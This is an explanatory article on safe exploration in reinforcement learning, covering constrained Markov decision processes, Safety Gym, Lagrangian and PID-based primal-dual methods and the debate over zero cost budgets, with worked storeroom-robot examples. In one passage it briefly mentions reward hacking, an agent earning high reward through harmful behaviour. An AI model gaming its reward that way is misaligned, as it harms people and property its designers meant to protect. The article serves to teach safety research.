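# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: the constrained decision process, sparse rewards and image observations

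## What safe exploration asks of a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical score, and shifts towards whatever scored well, without being shown the right action. Some of the actions it tries can damage the machine it controls or hurt people nearby. Safe exploration is the problem of learning in this way while keeping the harm within a limit that the designer has set. The limit applies during learning as well as afterwards, so the agent has to avoid harmful actions before it knows which ones are harmful.

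### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a small wheeled robot has to cross a storeroom to a charging dock without hitting the shelves. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, including the robot's position, heading and speed, and the positions of the shelves and the dock. An *action* is one command to the motors, lasting perhaps a tenth of a second. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. It can be a lookup table for a toy problem, but for a real robot it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights. After every action the robot is in a new state and the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. A designer might set the reward to 1 for reaching the dock and 0 for everything else, or give a small reward for each centimetre of progress. An *episode* is one attempt, which begins at the starting position and ends when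 the robot docks or time runs out. The robot then goes back to the start.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent does slightly better by reaching it sooner.

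The *value function* gives the return an agent can expect from each state if it follows a particular policy. A spot with a clear run to the dock has a higher value than one wedged behind a shelf, even if the reward at both is zero. To predict harm instead, we can replace the reward with a count of collisions, and the value function then predicts how many collisions lie ahead.

If the next state depends only on the present state, the action and chance, the set-up is a *Markov decision process*. If the probabilities of moving between states are known and there are few enough states to list, a computer can work out the best policy without moving the robot. Usually the probabilities are unknown, so the agent has to learn by acting. For example, it learns how far the robot slides on a dusty floor by braking on one.

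The agent also has to try actions that don't look best. If it always took the action with the highest estimated value, the first route that reached the dock might look best forever, because the agent would collect no data on the others. Learning algorithms therefore include exploration, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes as taking actions that don't seem ideal given current information but help the agent learn about its environment. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action some small fraction of the time. Another, R-max, treats every action the agent has rarely tried as if it gave the highest possible reward.

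Neither recipe accounts for danger. Random actions will sooner or later steer the robot into a shelf, and R-max makes an untested staircase look attractive. Amodei and colleagues add the less obvious concern that more sophisticated exploration could do more harm than random moves. A robot that moves at random may never reach the stairs, but one that keeps going in the same direction for a hundred steps will.

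### Three demands that go by the same name

Researchers use "safe" to mean several different properties, and Bista (2026) warns in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* that papers on safe reinforcement learning often solve different problems. Much of the confusion comes from treating three separate requirements as one.

The mildest requirement is that the final policy be safe. It has to be safe only once training ends and the designer freezes it, so the robot may hit the shelves four thousand times while learning. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) calls this "safe deployment" and reserves "safe exploration" for methods that guarantee safety throughout training.

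A harder demand is that the agent be safe throughout training. Learning produces a long series of slightly different policies, and every one the agent runs must stay within the safety limit. Commonly, the designer records harm as a *cost*, separate from the reward, such as 1 for each collision, and sets a *budget* for the expected cost of an episode. This is the constrained Markov decision process, the standard formal statement of the problem. Because the budget limits only an average, it still allows accidents. If the budget is one collision per ten episodes, a training run of 2,000 episodes can stay within it throughout and still produce about 200 collisions.

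The strictest requirement is that no harmful event ever occur. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, express this as a hard limit on the cost of each step, so safe steps cannot offset a bad one. In one of their examples, a robot holding a glass may release it only over a stable surface, since a single bad release can break the glass however safe the other steps were.

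Zhao and colleagues divide the methods that aim at a per-step limit into those that meet it only after learning has converged and those that meet it with every intermediate policy. A claim of "zero collisions" may therefore mean zero after training, with any number during it. A literal guarantee is impossible on most physical machines because, as Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observed in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, there is typically some very small chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the system. Guarantees in this field usually hold with a high probability that the designer chooses.

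### What a simulator removes

In a simulator, a crash only means a reset, so the policies used during training don't all have to be safe, and individual harmful events are allowed during training. The designer's only remaining safety requirements are those for the finished policy when it controls a real robot. Training in a simulator is the usual solution, and for many tasks it is enough. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) notes that the use of reinforcement learning without any simulator remains largely limited, because the methods need massive amounts of data and are unsafe while they explore.

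But simulators are never exact. The real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, or people may walk through the storeroom in ways that nobody modelled. A policy can adapt to these differences by continuing to learn on the real robot. Safety during training then matters again, as does any ban on single harmful events, and mistakes can now break hardware. Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary. They suggested that the agent learn about danger in simulation and then explore more conservatively in the real world.

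Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, follow roughly that plan and have tested it on physical hardware. They also state the problem's central asymmetry, which is that an agent may perform badly at its task while it learns but must respect the safety constraint in every episode.

### Where the problem came from

A 2012 paper by Moldovan and Abbeel is an early formal treatment of safe exploration. At the time, nearly all proofs that an exploring agent would eventually learn to act well assumed *ergodicity*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can eventually undo any mistake. This assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot undo a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel argued that most physical systems would break before any reasonable amount of exploration had taken place.

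"Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes" defines safety as the ability to return. A policy is safe at level δ if, when someone calls off the experiment, the agent can still get back to its starting state with probability at least δ. For example, a novice pilot of a model helicopter hovers so low that switching it off still gives a safe landing. Deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. The paper therefore uses a stricter constraint that can be solved efficiently but rules out some safe exploration, and tests it on grid worlds of up to 50 by 100 squares.

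In one of their counter-examples, an agent has two equally likely maps of a building. Both maps show a way back from room B, but one route runs through the upper corridor and the other through the lower. The agent knows that a way back exists, but entering B is still unsafe because the agent doesn't know which route to take. To guarantee safety, it needs a single return plan that works often enough across the maps it considers possible. Later methods still account for this uncertainty, but defining safety as reversibility has been less successful because it forbids good irreversible actions along with bad ones.

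Four years later Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. Their running example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They granted that hand-written rules are often enough, such as an override that makes a helicopter climb when it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance, which is unlikely for a system that runs a power grid. They also asked for a suite of test environments with varied pitfalls that a clever agent could predict but a careless one would fall into.

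Amodei also helped create the benchmark that came closest to meeting that request. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constrained learning, which keeps reward and cost separate, as the standard form of the problem, and introduced Safety Gym to measure progress on it. OpenAI's public announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), illustrates the choice with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be profitable. In constrained learning, the designer fixes the acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

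Safety Gym is a set of simulated obstacle courses for three robots. Point turns and moves on a flat plane, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs. Each robot has three tasks, which are reaching a goal, pressing the correct button, and pushing a box to a goal. The courses contain various combinations of danger zones on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The three robots, three tasks and two obstacle densities make 18 environments. Nine more have no hazards, so researchers can check that an algorithm can do the task at all. The layout changes at random before every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a path. At each step the cost is 1 if the robot is doing something unsafe and 0 otherwise.

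Ray and colleagues recommended measuring the average return, the average cost per episode, and the *cost rate*, which is the total cost incurred in training divided by the number of steps. Multiplying the cost rate by the average episode length gives the cost of the average training episode, which the researcher can compare with the budget. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same cost rate as a steady one, so a low cost rate does not establish that every policy during training was safe.

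All this is history, though the benchmark remains in use: Wendl and colleagues ran part of their 2026 experiments on it.

### Three difficulties

The standard Safety Gym environments are easier than a real storeroom in two ways. They all reward the agent for progress towards the goal, although the software can also be set to reward completion only. The robots also sense obstacles through a simulated lidar, a distance sensor, and by default the program computes its readings from the objects' known positions and separates them by type of object.

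Even with that help, the agent has to learn from data where danger begins. In Safety Gym, it learns that a danger zone incurs a cost by driving into one. To predict harm before it happens, it needs either experience of something similar or outside knowledge. As and colleagues consider safety unrealistic without any prior knowledge, and their own method starts from a set of policies already known to be safe. A cautious agent also gathers most of its data well inside the safe region, so its predictions are likely to be poorest near the edge, where it most needs them to be accurate.

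Rewards for progress are often unavailable, so the agent may receive no reward until it succeeds. If the robot earns 1 at the dock and 0 everywhere else, an episode that stops a metre short scores the same as one that never leaves the corner. The agent has to search without guidance until it first reaches the dock, and every extra step is another chance to hit something. A safety limit can make the search longer by closing off places the robot would have to pass through.

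Finally, a camera does not show the state directly. Murphy gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what is in front of it. An image of a door could come from many locations, each of which may call for a different action. In the storeroom, two aisles may look identical even though one ends at a staircase. A single sharp frame also does not show speed, so a robot that will stop before the shelf can see the same image as one that will hit it.

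## The constrained Markov decision process

The designer of the storeroom robot wants it to reach the dock and leave the shelves standing. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, represents these two goals separately. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) set out the theory, and papers on safe reinforcement learning still cite it for the definition.

### The definition

A CMDP consists of:

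- a set of states s and a set of actions a
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a distribution ρ over starting states
- a reward r(s, a) for each step
- a cost c(s, a) for each step, which is zero or positive
- a budget d

Each policy π then has two expected totals:

J_r(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …]

J_c(π) = E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …]

E is the average over the randomness in the starting state, the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The problem is to find a policy π that maximises J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

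A policy that meets the budget is *feasible*, and one whose expected cost exceeds it is in violation. Violation is therefore a property of the policy, which can still complete many episodes without causing harm. Each kind of harm can have its own cost and budget.

Many papers discount the cost as they discount the reward, so later collisions count for less. With γ = 0.99, a collision 200 steps into the episode counts as only 0.13 of a collision. A policy that causes one at that point in 70% of its episodes has a discounted cost of about 0.094, which would be within a budget of 0.1. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) avoids this by using episodes of fixed length and undiscounted sums. The examples below also use undiscounted sums.

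Safe exploration requires every policy π₁, …, π_N that the agent runs while learning to satisfy J_c(π_n) ≤ d. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability over the data the agent happens to collect, every policy it runs has an expected cost within the budget. Measuring the expected cost exactly would take infinitely many episodes, so experimenters estimate it by averaging over a finite number of test runs.

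### A choice between two paths

Suppose the robot can reach the dock in two ways. The short path pays 10 and causes a collision, with a cost of 1, with probability 0.2. The long path pays 6 and never causes a collision. The budget is 0.1. A policy here comes down to one number, the probability p of taking the short path:

J_r = 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

J_c = 0.2p

The return rises with p, so the best policy takes the short path as often as the budget allows. The condition 0.2p ≤ 0.1 limits p to at most 0.5, so the robot takes the short path half the time. Its average return is 8, and it has an average of one collision in every ten episodes.

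A robot that cannot choose at random must always take the long path and earn 6, because always taking the short path has an expected cost of 0.2, twice the budget. Choosing at random therefore adds 2 points. It would add nothing in an ordinary Markov decision process, where some deterministic policy is always optimal.

The right choice at the fork also depends on how often the robot gets there. If half of all episodes begin with the robot already at the dock, the expected cost falls to 0.1p, and the robot can take the short path every time it reaches the fork. Without a constraint, the best action in a state doesn't depend on where episodes begin. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post that draws on Altman's book, Csaba Szepesvári uses a similar two-state example to show that a CMDP may have no single memoryless policy that is best for every starting distribution.

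### The linear program

A real storeroom has far too many policies to describe with one number. If the transition probabilities are known, though, a change of variables makes the problem tractable. Instead of asking what the robot should do in each state, ask how often it will be in each state and take each action. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that happens, discounted by γ so that the total stays finite. The collection of these numbers is the policy's *occupancy measure*. Both totals are now simple weighted sums, and the problem becomes:

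maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d

and, for every state s, Σₐ x(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

with every x(s, a) ≥ 0.

The condition for every state is that the robot can act there only as often as it starts or arrives there. Any set of numbers that satisfies this condition corresponds to a policy, which is easy to calculate from the numbers. For example, if the solution has the robot at a junction 4 times on average and turning left 3 of those times, the policy turns left there with probability 3/4.

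The objective and constraints are all linear in x, so this is a *linear program*, which standard software can solve efficiently. The course notes *Linear programming formulation* use the same formulation but minimise costs instead of maximising rewards. For the two paths, the unknowns are the frequencies x_short and x_long, which must add up to 1. The program maximises 10x_short + 6x_long subject to 0.2x_short ≤ 0.1, and the solution is x_short = x_long = 0.5.

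The geometry of the linear program explains why the best policy may have to choose actions at random. The permitted values of x form a solid with flat faces, and a linear program always has a best solution at one of the corners. Without the cost limit, every corner is a deterministic policy. The cost limit cuts through the solid and creates new corners where the cut crosses an edge. Each of these lies between two deterministic policies and is a mixture of the two.

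A CMDP with n constraints always has an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states, according to a result in Altman's book that Szepesvári reports. With one budget, the robot therefore needs to choose randomly in at most one state. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, by Feinberg and Shwartz, describes optimal policies that similarly limit the random choices along any single run, though these policies may change over time.

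Some designers would rather avoid randomized policies. Szepesvári gives autonomous driving as a case where randomness is hard to defend, since someone may later have to explain what the car did. But allowing only deterministic policies makes the problem much harder to solve. Eugene Feinberg showed in 2000 that even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard.

### Putting a price on cost

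The linear program needs known transition probabilities and a list of states, and a learning agent usually has neither. Most learning algorithms start instead from the *Lagrangian*, which charges the agent for going over the budget:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 sets how much each unit of cost lowers L. For a fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so maximising L is the same as solving an ordinary Markov decision process with the reward r − λc. One can apply any standard reinforcement learning algorithm to that problem.

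In the two-path example, the short path earns 10 and incurs an expected charge of 0.2λ, while the long path earns 6 and incurs none. The two are equally attractive when 10 − 0.2λ = 6, which gives

λ = (10 − 6) / 0.2 = 20.

Below this critical price the agent always takes the short path, and above it always the long one.

The best value of L is 10 − 0.1λ when λ is below 20, from the short path, and 6 + 0.1λ when λ is above 20, from the long path. It is 9 at λ = 10, 8 at λ = 20, and 9 again at λ = 30. A feasible policy never incurs a net penalty, so the best value of L at any λ is at least as high as the best return within the budget. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound on that return, and finding the λ with the lowest bound is the *dual problem*. Here the lowest bound is 8, which is also the return of the best feasible policy. The difference between the lowest bound and the best feasible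 return is the *duality gap*, which is zero in this example.

The critical price is also the rate at which return increases with the budget. Raising the budget from 0.10 to 0.11 lets the robot take the short path 55% of the time. Its return rises by 0.2 to 8.2, a rate of 20 per unit of budget.

CMDPs generally have zero duality gap. This is slightly surprising, because the two totals are complicated, non-convex functions of the policy, and problems of that kind often have a gap. Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, proved that linear programs of this type have no gap under suitable conditions. Paternain and colleagues, in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), proved the same for a general class of policies in reinforcement learning. The result is easier to understand in terms of the occupancy measure x, because the problem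 is linear in x.

Finding the right price does not by itself solve the problem, and Szepesvári calls the belief that it does the scalarization fallacy. At a price of 20, both paths are worth 6 after the charge, so every value of p gives the same L. The best policy maximises L, but so do the policy that always takes the short path and exceeds the budget and the policy that always takes the long path and gives up 2 points. Szepesvári compares this with rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy does equally well against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

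Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that moves among two monitoring posts and a central point. It must spend at least a third of its time at each post and as much of the rest as possible at the centre. From the centre it can go to either post, and from a post it can stay or return to the centre. The agent meets these requirements exactly if it chooses between its two available moves by a fair coin toss. No weighting of the three places leads the agent to that policy. If the posts have less weight than the centre, the agent returns to the centre at every opportunity. If one post has the most weight, the agent stays there forever. If all three have the same weight, every policy is equally good, so the weights give the agent no guidance.

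So the multiplier gives the optimal return but doesn't necessarily determine an optimal policy. Learning algorithms that adjust the multiplier during training can move it back and forth across the critical value, and the policy switches from one extreme to the other each time it crosses.

### Why a penalty in the reward is not a constraint

Many designers use a fixed penalty instead of a budget. The robot's reward becomes r − λc, with λ chosen in advance. In the two-path example, λ = 19 gives an expected cost of 0.2, and λ = 21 gives a return of 6. No value of λ reliably produces the policy with a return of 8 that stays within the budget.

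The designer also has to choose a fixed penalty without fully knowing the environment. Suppose the designer expects a collision probability of 0.2 and sets the penalty at 25 to be on the safe side. The short path is then worth 10 − 5 = 5, and the robot takes the long one. But the floor has better grip than the designer expected, and the true probability is 0.15. The short path is now worth 10 − 3.75 = 6.25, so the robot takes it every time. Its expected cost is 0.15, which exceeds the budget of 0.1 even though the storeroom is safer than the designer thought. With the constraint, the robot would take the short path two-thirds of the time, earn about 8.7 and stay at 0.1. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make the general point that the right coefficients depend on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know.

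A more careful penalty applies only to the excess over the budget. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained policy optimisation, notes that the shape of such a penalty matters. A smooth penalty, such as a coefficient ρ times the square of the excess, generally matches the constraint only as ρ goes to infinity. In the two-path example, the best policy under a squared penalty exceeds the budget by 10/ρ, so a coefficient of 1,000 still leaves an expected cost of 0.11. A penalty proportional to the excess has a sharp corner at the budget, and in this example any coefficient above 20 gives exactly the right policy. In general, such exactness requires extra conditions. In deep reinforcement learning, large coefficients also make the training signal noisier and can make the agent too cautious.

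Even the well-behaved version isn't an ordinary reward. The environment gives an ordinary reward at each step, but the excess depends on the average over all the episodes a policy might produce. This bears on the *reward hypothesis* of Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, which is that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of one reward. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is limiting for problems with constraints on expected totals, because a CMDP can't in general be recast as an ordinary decision process with the same states and actions.

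### What different constraints permit

Capping the expected total is only one way to limit harm. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations. The table covers five limits that matter most for exploration, with examples from the storeroom.

| Constraint | Example of a limit | A case it permits | A case it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
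| Expected total cost | At most 0.1 collisions per episode on average | Ten collisions in one episode out of 100, and none in the rest | One collision in every fifth episode |
| Probability of harm | At most a 10% chance of any collision in an episode | Ten collisions in one episode out of 20 | One light collision in every fifth episode |
| Limit at every step | Speed never above 1 metre per second | A whole hour at 0.9 metres per second | One step at 1.1 in an otherwise slow episode |
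| Almost-sure total | No episode uses more than one battery charge | 99% of a charge in every episode | Half a charge on average, but a flat battery once in 1,000 episodes |
| Budget of zero | No collision, ever | The long path every time | The short path once in 1,000 episodes |

Limiting the average number of collisions per episode also limits the probability of a collision. Every episode with a collision adds at least 1 to the count, so the probability cannot exceed the expected number. A policy that averages 0.1 collisions per episode has at most a 10% chance of a collision in any episode. But a low probability does not guarantee a low average. A policy that has ten collisions in one episode out of 20, and none in the rest, has a 5% chance of a collision but averages 0.5 per episode. Wachi and colleagues note that limits on the probability of harm over a whole episode are hard to optimise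 directly, so researchers often limit the expected count instead and accept that this is stricter than necessary.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases the cost on a permitted probability δ for walking and flying robots. In an episode of T + 1 steps, the cost is 1 − δ/(T+1) in an unsafe state and −δ/(T+1) in a safe one, and the expected total must not exceed zero. The δ/(T+1) subtracted at each step adds up to δ over the episode, so the constraint limits the expected number of unsafe steps to at most δ. Discounting weakens this guarantee by an amount that vanishes as the discount factor γ approaches 1, and a slightly stricter constant restores it.

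A limit on average damage can also allow large differences between episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows this with a small experiment in which an agent can go left, for 1 unit of reward and 1 unit of damage, or go right and stop. If no episode may exceed 5 units of damage, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so the damage is always 5. If only the average must stay at 5, one optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. A sixth of its episodes have no damage and about 13% have more than 10 units, but its average return is the same, so the expected-cost constraint does not favour the steadier policy.

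*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates a total budget with an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery is empty. A limit on the average would be wrong here, because charge left over from one trip doesn't help a car that runs out on another.

The agent has to track its accumulated cost to obey such a limit in every episode. Wachi and colleagues show that a limit on the total is equivalent to a limit at every step, if each step's limit is the remaining budget. A robot that may suffer 5 units of damage and has already suffered 3 can take an action that causes 2 more but not one that causes 3. The remaining budget becomes part of the state, so the agent can behave differently when little is left. The agent also has to look ahead, because a car with 2 units of charge may be on a road where the next station is 3 units away. *Beyond Hard Constraints*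 (2026) formalises this by defining, for each budget, the set of states from which some policy can keep the expected future cost within that budget.

The method in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead computes a limit for the current step from the remaining budget and time, and changes any proposed action that would exceed it. A step limit can also vary with the surroundings, as a speed limit does along a road.

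At a budget of zero, the expected-cost limit, the limit on the probability of harm and the almost-sure limit all forbid the same policies. Costs are never negative, so the average can be zero only if the cost is zero in every episode, apart from events of probability zero. Wachi and colleagues observe that almost-sure constraints usually give more safety and less reward. In the two-path example, moving the budget from 0.1 to zero lowers the return by 2 points and removes every collision.

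### The argument over zero budgets

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that the budget should be zero for serious harm. They accept positive budgets for things like energy use and wear, but contend that when a cost represents a catastrophe, a positive budget encodes an arbitrary idea of acceptable risk. Nobody can say why 0.1 collisions with a person would be tolerable but 0.2 would not. They add that researchers end up tuning the budget, when it should be part of the problem definition. A common budget in Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym, is 25 units of cost per episode.

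To test the effect of a positive budget, Wagner and colleagues trained existing algorithms with budgets of zero and 15. On the easier tasks, the algorithms used up the larger budget and became much less safe, with little gain in reward. On the harder tasks, reward rose modestly and safety clearly fell. These results weaken the usual argument that positive budgets allow useful gains in performance.

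One reply is that a zero budget may leave no useful policy. If the storeroom had no long path, the agent could avoid every possible collision only by staying still. If the long path had a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, a zero budget would rule out both paths. Moldovan and Abbeel expected physical machines to have some small chance of breakage whatever the agent does, so a zero budget may leave such machines with no feasible policy at all. Liu and colleagues require a positive budget in their definition. Their guarantee for policies with no violation also depends on the Slater constant, which is how far below the budget the safest policy stays, and this cannot be positive when the budget is zero.

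A zero budget can also stop the agent from learning. Suppose an aisle that leads to the dock is safe for a robot that keeps to the left, but early in training the robot sometimes clips the shelf on the right. The quickest way to reduce the cost is to stay out of the aisle, and a robot that does so never learns to keep left. Wagner and colleagues construct a small decision process in which *constrained policy optimization* (CPO), an algorithm that tries to keep every update within the budget, gets stuck in this way. Methods that adjust a multiplier have a different difficulty. Measured cost is never below zero, so the multiplier can never decrease, even if it gets too high.

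Their experiments support this. In a task where the Point robot has to reach a series of goals, CPO with a zero budget incurred no cost in 86% of episodes, but its average reward was −1.5. The reward is for progress, so a robot that stood still would have scored higher. Their own algorithm, SB-TRPO, requires only part of the largest cost reduction available at each update, which leaves room to improve at the task. Its average reward was 2.4, but only 68% of its episodes were free of cost, and its average cost was 18, more than even the budget of 15 that they criticise. None of the methods came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. All the experiments were in simulation, and Wagner and colleagues exclude safety during training from their scope, although a zero budget would be hardest to meet then.

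Setting the budget to zero still leaves an arbitrary number, though the case against arbitrary budgets is a good one. Someone still has to decide whether to deploy a robot that incurs a cost in a third of its episodes, and that figure only reflects where training ended. For intolerable harm, a very low limit on its probability, set in advance, is at least something the designer can defend and the tester can check.

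### What the designer has to supply

The formulation requires someone to have written the cost function. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, uses five common types of cost. A robot incurs a cost for hitting an obstacle or entering a hazardous area, for exceeding a speed limit, for rising above a set height, for touching the ground with a forbidden limb, or for leaving a permitted region. Some of these costs are either 0 or 1, while others grow with the size of the breach, so a budget of 25 might allow 25 brief touches in one task and a single deep intrusion in another.

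Adding costs together also sets how much each kind of harm counts relative to the others. If a scraped shelf has a cost of 1 and an injured worker has a cost of 100, the constraint treats a hundred scrapes as equal to one injury. A designer who finds that unacceptable can give injuries their own cost and budget.

Wendl and colleagues value separating reward from cost because it prevents an agent from earning a high reward through harmful behaviour, a form of reward hacking. This protects only against harms included in the cost function. If the function counts only contact between the robot and a shelf, a robot that pushes a trolley into the shelf incurs no cost.

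The agent must also be able to observe the cost. Liu and colleagues assume that the agent knows the reward and cost functions and has to learn only the transition probabilities, though they say the results extend easily to unknown reward and cost functions. A simulator reports the cost at every step. A real robot depends on a bump sensor, or on a person who looks at the shelves afterwards, and if labels are scarce the robot has to learn the cost function as well. Missed harm leads to constraint violations. If the bump sensor detects only half of all collisions, the short path appears to have an expected cost of 0.1 per episode when the true figure is 0.2, so taking it every time seems to fit the budget.

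## How constrained learning algorithms work and why they break the constraint while learning

Most constrained learning algorithms start with a policy that ignores harm and correct it as it incurs costs. The most common ones learn the Lagrange multiplier λ, the penalty per unit of cost, alongside the policy. Researchers call these *primal-dual* methods because the policy belongs to the original (primal) problem and the multiplier to the dual problem.

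### The primal-dual loop

Each update has four steps:

1. The robot runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, and the program records every reward and cost.
2. The program estimates the average return and the average cost per episode. It also trains two *critics*, neural networks that predict future reward and future cost.
3. It adjusts the policy to earn more of r − λc.
4. It adjusts the price by the rule λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c − d)), where α is a step size. The price rises if the cost exceeded the budget and falls if the cost was below it.

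The loop then repeats with the new policy and penalty weight. Step 3 can use almost any ordinary learning algorithm, and Bista notes that popular ones such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) need only small code changes.

Suppose the robot in the two-path example starts with λ = 0 and α = 1, runs 100 episodes per update, and always takes the path that is better under the current λ. It starts with the short path, where the expected number of collisions per episode is 0.2. This is 0.1 over the budget, so λ rises by about 0.1 per update. The long path becomes better only when λ passes 20, which takes about 200 updates. By then the robot has run 20,000 episodes and had about 4,000 collisions, twice as many as the budget allows.

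The robot takes the long path and has no collisions, so the penalty on collisions drops by 0.1 and the short path becomes attractive again. The robot then keeps alternating between the two paths. Its average cost equals the budget of 0.1, but half of the policies it runs have an expected cost of 0.2.

An average over training hides this. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) uses a stricter measure, *cost regret*, which adds up the amounts by which successive policies exceed the budget and subtracts nothing for policies that stay below it. In the example, cost regret is about 20 after 200 updates and then grows by 0.1 every two updates for as long as training continues.

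A larger step size shortens the wait. With α = 10, the price reaches 20 after 20 updates and about 400 collisions. This works well here because the robot responds fully to each new price. A neural network policy changes only a little per update, so a fast-rising price can go far past the right value before the policy has adjusted. According to Bista, a multiplier that reacts too slowly lets the policy violate the constraint, while one that reacts too aggressively makes the policy overly conservative. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that proofs that these methods converge have relied on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy, so many policies may violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

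The right step size also depends on the units of the reward. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the best policy stays the same but the critical price rises to 200. With α = 1, the robot then takes 2,000 updates to reach that price and collides about 40,000 times in the process. Stooke and colleagues reduce this sensitivity by rescaling the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's. In their tests, learning then changed very little when they made the rewards ten times larger or smaller.

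The designer could also start with a high penalty λ. If λ started at 30, the robot would take the long path without colliding for about 100 updates, while λ fell to 20. But the designer doesn't know the critical value of λ in advance. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried a starting penalty of 1,000 on simple simulated robots. The robots stayed within the budget, but their returns could be much lower.

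A high initial penalty weight can also fall before the agent needs it. In one of Achiam and colleagues' tasks, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. Under the primal-dual method, it roughly met the constraint until about the 350th update, when it learned to run. Its cost then rose sharply, and the penalty weight could not increase fast enough to keep up.

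### Damping the oscillation

The two-path example also explains why costs oscillate in more realistic training. Suppose the robot changes p, its probability of taking the short path, gradually instead of switching outright. The Lagrangian is 6 + 4p − λ(0.2p − 0.1), so its slope in p is 4 − 0.2λ. If p and λ both follow their slopes continuously, then

dp/dt = 4 − 0.2λ

dλ/dt = 0.2p − 0.1

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

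d²p/dt² = −0.04(p − 0.5)

This is the equation of a spring without friction. The probability swings around 0.5 indefinitely, so the policy exceeds the budget half the time. The Lagrange multiplier keeps rising as long as the cost is above the budget, so it peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. By then the cost is already back at the budget, and the high multiplier pushes it further down than necessary.

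Stooke and colleagues saw the same quarter-cycle lag when they trained Doggo, Safety Gym's four-legged robot. They recognised the usual price rule as *integral control*, in which a controller responds to the sum of past errors. Engineers often add two further terms to make a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, and the same can be done with the price:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

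Here Δ is the current excess over the budget, I is the running sum of past excesses, and ∂ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. Each K sets the strength of its term. In the two-path example, the proportional term adds −0.04 K_P dp/dt to the spring equation, which acts as friction and makes the swings die out. The derivative term raises the multiplier whenever the cost is rising, even below the budget.

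In most of the Safety Gym environments Stooke and colleagues tried, the ordinary Lagrange multiplier made costs oscillate or overshoot. Adding a proportional term removed most of the oscillation and kept returns high over a wide range of settings. A very fast integral term also removed the oscillation, but it lowered returns because the multiplier jumped between extremes and interrupted learning. With the derivative term, costs approached the cost limit more slowly and did not overshoot.

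PID control reduces the lag but still responds only to costs that the robot has already incurred, and researchers still report oscillation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the PID rule with a controller that estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them, and shows that the ordinary and PID rules are special cases of this controller. All of the paper's tests were in simulation.

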